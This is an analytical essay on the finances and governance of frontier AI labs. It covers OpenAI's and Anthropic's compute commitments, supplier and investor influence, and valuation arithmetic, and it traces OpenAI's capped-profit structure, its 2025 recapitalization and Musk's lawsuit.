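A term sheet or letter of intent records a proposed deal and usually doesn't oblige either company to buy anything. OpenAI's contracts with the four suppliers that have dollar amounts under contract total about $710 billion. That is more than its $600 billion plan, so some of the money must fall due after 2030. Adding Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, would double-count some capacity because Oracle supplies part of it. OpenAI also expects to share Stargate's costs with Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX, according to Reuters.

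If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and OpenAI spends $50 billion of it this year, as Brockman testified, it would spend an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027. That is nearly twice the $105 billion of revenue it expects in 2027, so it would need either several more years of very fast growth or much more money from investors. Because the $856 billion is a plan, OpenAI could cut its spending to the level of its binding orders without breaching any supplier contract, whereas the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by 2030 is already under contract.

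### Suppliers that own part of the lab

Several of Anthropic's computing suppliers have also bought its shares. In November 2025, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, part of it on Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and has an option to invest another $20 billion. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares alongside its supply deal. Before the listing, Anthropic also arranged a separate $26 billion sale of shares to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

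One worry is that a supplier invests in a lab, the lab uses the money to buy from the supplier, and the supplier reports higher sales even if the lab's customers have paid for none of it. Anthropic's accounts show little sign of this so far, because its customers have in effect paid for most of its computing. The worry applies more to OpenAI, which burns much more cash and has suppliers among its investors too.

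The suppliers' shares in Anthropic give them little formal control. Amazon can own no more than 12% of the company and has no votes, board seat or board observer. Anthropic created a class of non-voting shares, which it says are held mainly by "strategic business partners". The suppliers have more influence as suppliers and resellers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

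Suppliers' loans push a lab to grow more directly than their shareholdings do. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, released as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Google may provide up to $20 billion of financing and Broadcom up to $42 billion, according to UA.News. If Anthropic slowed its expansion, it would get Amazon's instalments later or not at all. Anthropic does not need the money now, but a lab with less cash would find that condition hard to ignore.

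Share ownership could also make a supplier more forgiving. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic was worth several times that valuation by November. If Anthropic used much less of Amazon's cloud than it had promised, Amazon could insist on a payment that might ruin a company it partly owned, or accept a smaller one and keep the value of its shares. It would probably accept the smaller payment, though it might ask for something in exchange.

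### Whether the contracts lock a lab in

Long-term compute contracts oblige a lab to find the money to pay for them, which may or may not require training larger models. The lock-in claim is that a lab with such contracts has to keep training larger models, and this is true only if the lab can't raise the money another way.

A lab can choose how to use the compute it has contracted for. Anthropic runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of it in the first half of 2026. Training, research and the company's own use took at least 66%. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on computing for customers. If it moved $1 billion of capacity from training to customers, it could earn several billion dollars more, as long as customers would buy that capacity at the same price. They probably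 would have in 2026, when Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Postponing a large training run may therefore make it easier for a lab to pay its suppliers in the short run.

Safety research brings in no such revenue. But when a lab has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, giving some of it to safety research doesn't increase the bill. A tenth of Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months would be about $7 billion of computing. Anthropic would give up whatever else it would have done with those chips, such as selling more of Claude or improving it.

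Repurposing works less well over several years, because a lab that stops improving its models eventually loses customers, as Amodei conceded to Patel. The lab may then earn too little to pay for capacity it ordered when its models were the best available. The contracts therefore add to the pressure, because losing customers could bankrupt the lab. But the need for newer models comes from competition, and a lab whose customers stayed with an older model could pay its suppliers without developing a new one.

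Labs can also renegotiate, but the clearest cuts have been to deals that were not yet binding. Nvidia never made the $100 billion investment in its letter of intent with OpenAI, and instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas. Altman's $1.4 trillion figure also included some deals that never became firm orders.

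Anthropic's contracts have also changed after signing, but they have grown. Its SpaceX deal was worth nearly $45 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal was listed at up to $84.5 billion in the September draft of the prospectus and up to $120.5 billion by October. Microsoft's contract grew from $30 billion to $44.9 billion in under a year. These changes show that suppliers will reopen a contract for a customer that wants more. No frontier lab has yet had to ask for a large reduction in a binding minimum, so nobody knows how Google or Amazon would respond.

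SpaceX offers a better precedent for resale. It built its Colossus data centers to train Grok and now rents part of them to Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX telling investors that it could use the capacity for its own models while also "providing access to select compute capacity to third-party customers". A company with its own frontier lab thus found it worthwhile to sell computing capacity to a competitor. But SpaceX owns those data centers, and a lab that rents capacity from Google or Amazon would need their cooperation to resell it.

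Resale also depends on why the lab is selling. If demand for AI collapsed, every lab would be trying to sell capacity at once. The smaller suppliers might fail first, since many depend on borrowed money. In October 2026 Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that rely on AI data centers for their revenue, and he expected many of the smaller ones to go under. SpaceX competes with these companies, so Musk was not a neutral observer, but Anthropic also listed suppliers' financing as a risk.

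If a lab slowed down alone for safety reasons while demand for AI stayed high, it could easily find buyers for its spare computing capacity. They would mostly be other labs, which would use the chips to train their own frontier models. An industry-wide slowdown of the kind Amodei called for in September 2026 would avoid that problem but leave fewer buyers. If the slowdown agreement limited training but left labs free to serve customers, they could sell much of the spare capacity as inference, which would make their compute contracts easier to pay for than if the agreement limited all computing.

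## What investors and valuations demand of a lab

When a lab's revenue doesn't cover its bills, investors have to make up the difference. Under OpenAI's forecast for 2026, investors' money will pay for more than half of its spending. Hardly any of those investors can give the company orders, but they can still influence it because it will need more of their money and because the price they last paid affects what staff, lenders and later investors expect.

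### Power over a resource that a lab can't replace

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained this kind of influence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). According to their resource dependence theory, every organization needs things that outsiders control, such as money, materials and customers, and this control gives the outsiders power over it. That power is greater when the resource is important and the organization can't get it elsewhere. A resource can be important because the organization uses a lot of it, or because the organization would soon stop working without it. Electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a model, for example, but a lab can't train anything without it. The outsider also has to be free to withhold the resource or attach conditions to it, so a power company that must serve every customer gains little influence over any of them.

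OpenAI's investors meet most of these conditions. They supply a large share of its money, and it has few other sources. Borrowing is expensive because no major agency has given OpenAI a credit rating, according to Dina. Few investors can put billions of dollars into one company, and OpenAI and Anthropic were drawing on a similar group of them, according to *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

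Investors can also attach conditions to their funding. In March 2025 OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion funding round, most of it from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The round would shrink to $30 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*. The cut would have come entirely from SoftBank's share, so SoftBank could influence OpenAI's structure without needing a vote on it.

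Anthropic once depended on investors just as heavily, but in the first nine months of 2026 its operations brought in more cash than they used. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, power has shifted from its investors to its customers and suppliers. Dependence can also be mutual, since an investor with $30 billion in a lab has a lot to lose if the lab fails. That makes the investor's threat to withhold another billion less believable.

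### The growth built into a price

A high valuation creates pressure for growth even if no investor ever contacts the lab. People who buy shares in a risky company want a good return, and at a fast-growing lab nearly all of it has to come from a higher share price. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $81 billion at the end of October. The $1.5 trillion valuation counts staff's stock options and restricted shares; without them it is about $1.1 trillion. Suppose that the buyers want to earn 12% a year for five years. The company must then be worth

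$1.5 trillion × 1.12^5 ≈ $2.64 trillion

At the listing, investors paid about 18.5 times run-rate revenue. They would probably pay much less for a company that was growing more slowly, so suppose that in five years they pay six times revenue. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, that would be 24 times its profit. It would need

$2.64 trillion / 6 ≈ $440 billion of revenue

This is 5.4 times October's run rate, and reaching it takes growth of 40% a year. The answer depends heavily on the multiple, which nobody can know in advance:

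| Value as a multiple of revenue in five years | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $661 billion | 52% |
| 6 | $440 billion | 40% |
| 10 | $264 billion | 27% |
| 18.5 | $143 billion | 12% |

The calculation excludes new shares that Anthropic will issue to staff. If these added 3% a year to the share count, the $440 billion would rise to about $510 billion.

Growth of 40% a year would still be much slower than Anthropic's recent growth. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, and at that pace it would pass $440 billion in three years. That is about 1% of the $40 trillion opportunity in knowledge work that Anthropic estimated in its prospectus, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). But the $40 trillion is all the economic value that knowledge workers created in 2025, and customers will pay a lab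 only a fraction of what its models' work is worth to them.

Anthropic's growth could therefore slow a lot and still justify the listing price, but it could not stop. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion and investors paid six times that, the company would be worth $486 billion, about a third of what the buyers paid.

### What a falling price does to staff and founders

A lower share price would not reduce Anthropic's cash, but it would hurt its employees, because labs pay staff partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal. That pay accounts for the difference between reports that put OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion and those that put it at $13.5 billion. If its staff insisted on cash instead, OpenAI would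 burn about $10 billion more a year.

Someone who received 10,000 Anthropic shares at the listing price of $83 had $830,000 in stock, which would be worth $500,000 if the price fell to $50. Stock options, which let staff buy shares later at a fixed price, can lose even more of their value, since nobody would use an option to pay $83 for a share that sells for $50. The lab then has to hand out more shares or cash, or risk losing people to a rival whose share price is rising. The staff who build a model and argue about when to release it may therefore depend on the lab's growth for much of their wealth.

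In a down round, a private company sells new shares at a lower price than in its previous round. This dilutes existing holders, who end up with a smaller share of the company. For labs this valuable, dilution is a fairly modest problem. Raising the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 would mean selling 3.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and 7.5% at $600 billion. A down round also signals weakness, because lenders, job candidates and business customers learn that people who have seen the private accounts think the company is worth less than before.

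Founders and staff can lose much more through preference terms. Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closed. Suppose that investors paid $100 billion for 10% of a lab, valuing it at $1 trillion, and that founders and staff own the rest. A buyer later pays $300 billion for the whole lab:

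| | Investors | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Paper value at $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| Sale at $300 billion, no preference | $30 billion | $270 billion |
| Sale at $300 billion, with preference | $100 billion | $200 billion |

With the preference, the investors lose nothing, and founders and staff bear the whole $700 billion loss. Some preferred shares also entitle their holders to extra shares after a down round, which dilutes everyone else. These protections usually end when a company lists, because preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones. Until then, founders and staff have more reason than the investors to fear a lower price.

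### OpenAI's funding round in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, 64% more than in March. Two investors told Reuters the original target was $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. OpenAI justified the higher valuation by citing a sharp rise in revenue since July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*, and it hurried to finish before Anthropic went public. Before this, it had usually raised more than its target since releasing ChatGPT in 2022.

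| Date in 2026 | Target | Valuation | Raised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion or more | – |
| 30 October | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | – |
| 6 November | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion |
| Early December | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $15 billion |

The Financial Times reported the cut on 30 October, after some investors reduced their planned investments. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI had given investors more time. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026), in Greek, gives the fullest account of that story. An adviser to wealthy families said that none of his clients had shown interest, which he had never seen in a funding round for an AI company. The $15 billion figure comes from Tom's Hardware (2026), which also cites the Financial Times. The $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% above the March valuation, so this was not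 a down round, but two investors said OpenAI might have to list its shares for less.

Part of the difficulty came from the market. In October, the Nasdaq 100 had its worst month since March 2025. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change of mood to worries about spending on data centers and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Anthropic also listed for less than people had expected in early October. But it sold 19% more shares than planned, at a price above its advertised range, within weeks of OpenAI's cut, so the market can't be the whole explanation.

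Investors also had doubts about OpenAI. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports that the company's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also told investors its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had previously said. At $50 billion, the new price was 25 times revenue. On the assumptions used for Anthropic, OpenAI would need to grow 49% a year to reach the required revenue of about $367 billion in five years. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

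These complaints complicate the capital argument. Its fourth premise is that investors fund only labs that grow and stay near the frontier. OpenAI was doing both, but investors were worried about how much the growth cost. This pressure pushes a lab to sell more and spend less, which could mean smaller training runs. OpenAI did become more commercial during these months. It cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, hired a new chief revenue officer, and sped up its move into advertising. Competition with Anthropic would have been reason enough for the price cuts, so it's hard to say how much of this change was due to investors.

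### When a lab can refuse

OpenAI could have abandoned the round without running out of money. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to The Information, a technology news site cited in cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*, so its forecast implies a burn of about $41 billion over the other three. If it burns $15 billion of that in the last quarter, the new money roughly replaces it and OpenAI starts 2027 with about $100 billion. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. In early 2026 it forecast a burn of $85 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder, which would use up the remaining $60 billion that autumn. If revenue only doubled in 2027 instead of tripling, the money would last until about the spring of 2028.

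A lab with nearly two years of cash can displease its investors for a while. But it has to order computing capacity a year or more ahead, so it needs to know where its next funding will come from well before its cash runs out. According to Dina, a July presentation by OpenAI put the company's total cash burn from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. OpenAI began 2026 with $40 billion and has since agreed to raise up to $142 billion. Even if all of that arrives, it will need nearly $100 billion more.

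A lab that investors are competing to fund can choose those who accept its terms, including shares with few votes or none. DeepSeek did this when it put most of its investors into a partnership that Liang controls. In 2025 Anthropic planned to raise $5 billion but raised $13 billion because so many investors wanted shares (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time*). *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's structure could limit investors' oversight and that the company defends concentrated control as a way to reduce the risks of AI, but investors still bought the shares.

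Terms agreed in good times can outlast them, because a shareholder who accepted non-voting shares can't demand a vote later. But a lab still has to attract new investors, and its bargaining power with them disappears quickly. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and struggled to raise $20 billion in the autumn. Anthropic got its terms because its revenue was growing extraordinarily fast, so a lab that gave up growth for safety would weaken its position before its next funding round.

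OpenAI, in turn, had to push existing investors hard to complete its round, the adviser said, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. They had a reason to agree, since a failed round would have cut the value of their shares. The largest expected participant was a group from the United Arab Emirates that includes the state-backed fund MGX. The deal also gives OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the Gulf, according to Mint's *OpenAI's $30 billion funding ambition shrinks to $20 billion*. If OpenAI uses the option, it will depend on the same country for both money and chips. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect that to give the Emirati investors more influence than other investors with similar stakes.

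### Private backers and public shareholders

Private investors can bargain with a lab directly, as SoftBank did. Anthropic's public shareholders are too many and too scattered to do that, and the founders and trustees can outvote them. Going by formal power alone, shareholders have less leverage over a listed lab with Anthropic's structure than investors have over a private lab that needs another funding round.

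But public markets revalue a company far more often. OpenAI's official valuation stayed at $852 billion from March until November 2026, whatever its investors privately thought. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and $1.4 trillion by 1 December, a fall of a fifth in under two weeks. Any employee with shares could follow the price daily. Anthropic must also publish its results every quarter. If it held back a model for safety reasons, the lost revenue could show up within three months, and analysts with no inside knowledge would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. A private lab could explain the same decision in confidence to a few dozen investors.

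A bad quarter at Anthropic would probably make it harder for other labs to raise money. Armina Rosenberg, a fund manager who was waiting for an allocation of Anthropic shares, told Reuters that the company's public results would be "one of the clearest tests of whether the economics of AI are holding up". Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, said of the AI companies that "if one falls, they drag the others down with them". A safety-motivated lab's cost of capital therefore depends partly on its rivals' performance, which it can't control.

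Staying private gave OpenAI only limited protection from scrutiny. It gave its third-quarter results to investors on 10 November, and the press obtained them almost immediately. Its investors also complained to the Financial Times that it relied on unclear annualized figures and described its future spending using non-binding deals. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027 and will then have to publish booked revenue and signed commitments, as Anthropic did.

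## OpenAI's capped-profit company and its replacement

The capped-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 lasted until 2025, when its investors received ordinary shares that can rise in value without limit.

### A nonprofit that needed billions

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would do its research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. They announced that donors had committed $1 billion and said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

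According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about 14% of the $1 billion pledge.

Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that the founders' estimates of what they needed rose quickly. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that the smallest computer cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips. A month later he wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. In December 2018 Musk told his former colleagues that even several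 hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the effort needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI needed much less than that in the short term, and the founders gave up on a pure nonprofit because of what they expected to need later. In private notes from November 2017, reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money would not have made it move faster at the time. Nine days before Musk's email, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years of aggressive growth.

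OpenAI's leaders considered other sources of money. Brockman's July 2017 plan ended with a "government project", with question marks in place of a date. For a few weeks in early 2018, they considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion. Brockman reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk, who had tried to recruit donors, told him that donors would run away when they saw the $10 billion figure. Musk may have been right, but OpenAI spent only a few months testing whether he was.

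By the summer of 2017 all four men agreed on some kind of for-profit company, but they fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares, be chief executive and control the board at the start. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they admitted keeping quiet about their worries because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years. The prospect of a return had therefore begun to affect two founders' judgment before OpenAI had any investors. Musk stopped his donations, proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left in February 2018.

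OpenAI published these documents to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, and it chose which passages to include. Musk's lawyers quote a less flattering line from the same notes, where Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp here means a for-profit company with a public purpose.) The two sides disagree about who deceived whom, but neither disputes that the founders thought a nonprofit could not raise billions of dollars a year.

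### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners contribute money or work and receive a share of the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Each investor negotiated a cap on its returns, and any profits above the cap went to the nonprofit.

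OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes, and those directors could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the company's operating agreement warned investors that they might lose everything and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Altman wrote to Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

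The board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which the company defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's license covered only technology from before that point. In principle, the board's six directors could therefore deny Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, rights to later technology just when OpenAI's technology became most valuable.

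The table applies the cap to an investment of $1 billion. The last column uses a sevenfold cap to represent Altman's "single digits".

| What the stake earns | Nonprofit's part with a cap of 100 | Nonprofit's part with a cap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| $50 billion | $0 | $43 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $93 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $193 billion |

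With a cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who puts in $1 billion keeps the first $100 billion. To earn that much in 15 years, the investment would have to grow by 36% every year. In 2019, reaching the first-round cap would have looked very unlikely.

By 2025, OpenAI's first investors had nearly reached their cap of 100 times their investment. If an investor's share of the company stays constant, they reach that cap once the company is worth 100 times what it was worth when they bought in. OpenAI's value in 2019 is uncertain, but if it was $3 billion, the first investors would have reached their cap at $300 billion, OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2025. Later rounds diluted their shares, so the true threshold was higher, perhaps $600 billion if their stakes had halved. OpenAI removed the cap that October, when it was worth about $500 billion.

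### Microsoft's money and looser terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft managers had asked for the first billion partly because Google had pulled ahead using its own computing systems, GeekWire reports from evidence in the Musk trial. OpenAI said in 2019 that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license technology to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

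Under the 2023 deal, Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's returns until it reached a preset cap, according to Fortune (2023). GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. That is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits.

So a lab could raise $13 billion with capped profits, which is good evidence against the strictest form of the capital argument, that investors fund only companies that offer them uncapped profits. But Microsoft was an unusual investor, because it supplied much of the money as computing on its own cloud and could put OpenAI's models into its products. By the time of the trial in 2026, it had collected about $9.5 billion of revenue from the partnership. An investment fund gets none of those benefits, so a cap costs it more.

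The terms also became looser, and outsiders learned of this only from the press. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise over time. An investor whose returns grew more slowly than the cap would never reach it, so the change could have postponed the nonprofit's share indefinitely.

The AGI provision changed even more. Willison cites a report that the 2023 agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The 2019 provision had let the nonprofit cut Microsoft off for the sake of the mission, but under the reported definition it could do so only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

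### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power under the 2019 structure to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors did not warn Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and never clearly explained their reasons to him, according to The Next Web.

The directors who fired Altman lost within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their equity at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Many may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision, and nobody can say how many would have signed without the equity.

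The nonprofit board's other powers were no use to it because the company's most valuable parts could leave. The board could have canceled the staff's equity, but that would have given them another reason to go. Microsoft already had a license to the technology and owned the computers, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI itself.

Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the directors who dismissed Altman to stay on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the period, concluded that a structure meant to resist investors' pressure "now seems unworkable". The profit cap remained in force throughout the dispute but did not affect its outcome.

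### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's next two funding rounds reportedly gave investors the right to take back their money if the nonprofit kept control of the company. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* puts the amount at risk at $26.6 billion plus interest. OpenAI first proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, were an obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring because state law charges them with protecting the public's interest in a charity's assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI announced that the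 nonprofit would stay in control, and credited talks with both offices. A few days later its lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of the shares:

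| Owner | Share | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

All shareholders now hold the same kind of stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise would take growth of about 17% a year and make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares.

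The deal also kept the AGI provision but let an independent panel of experts decide whether AGI had been reached. In April 2026, a new agreement with Microsoft apparently ended the provision. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, regardless of what its technology can do, up to a total limit. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts that limit at $38 billion and says it could save OpenAI $97 billion. Any savings go to the company and so benefit all its shareholders.

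### What the attorneys general obtained

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions on which the two states agreed not to object to the recapitalization. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of shares that only it holds. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or give anyone else a vote on directors.

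On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the company's board. These terms are stronger than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

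Critics mainly object that the same people run both organizations. Ten of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board, although OpenAI promised to move one more to the Foundation alone within a year. The California agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duty to the mission, which the company's compliance officer helps provide. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the company. He overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023, but his description fits the years since much better. At the Musk trial, Nadella said he had not known of any full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026, and he could not name a grant it had made.

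While the restructuring was still under negotiation, the campaign Not For Private Gain objected that it would remove a legal duty. The old operating agreement obliged the company to advance the mission above everything else, but the directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty. The states' conditions restored that duty for safety and security only. Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts as a safety question, but the conditions leave room to argue over whether signing $300 billion of computing contracts or giving researchers less time because a rival is catching up does too.

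The states' power to enforce the terms is also limited. California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to change the mission or give up its special shares, and can then go to court. But California cannot veto these decisions, and the Foundation's board can surrender the Foundation's control.

### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI argues in its defence that the Foundation holds a stake worth $130 billion and stands to become the best-funded nonprofit in history. Under the cap, the Foundation had a right to profits above a threshold that the company's payouts had never come close to reaching. Even if later funding rounds reduced its share to 20%, the stake would be worth $250 billion at OpenAI's valuation in late 2026.

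Critics reply that the nonprofit owned much more before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks there is a case for more than $500 billion.

A rough model shows why they can disagree so widely. Let X be all the profit that OpenAI ever distributes and K the total that capped investors and employees could have claimed. Under the old rules the nonprofit would receive X − K, or nothing if X was smaller than K. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26 × X. The two are equal when

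X = K / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × K

Suppose that K was $500 billion. Nobody has published the real figure.

| Total profit distributed | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

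The Foundation is better off with shares than under the cap if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but far worse off if OpenAI earns trillions. OpenAI adopted the cap for the second possibility, writing in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff. The Foundation's warrant returns some of the upside, but OpenAI has published only an outline of how much. The critics are therefore right about the money if AGI will make its owners extraordinarily rich, though it is reasonable to prefer the shares if OpenAI is likely to become a large software company.

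### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring one kind of claim and two to bring the other, so he could sue only over harm that happened after August 2021 at the earliest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case.

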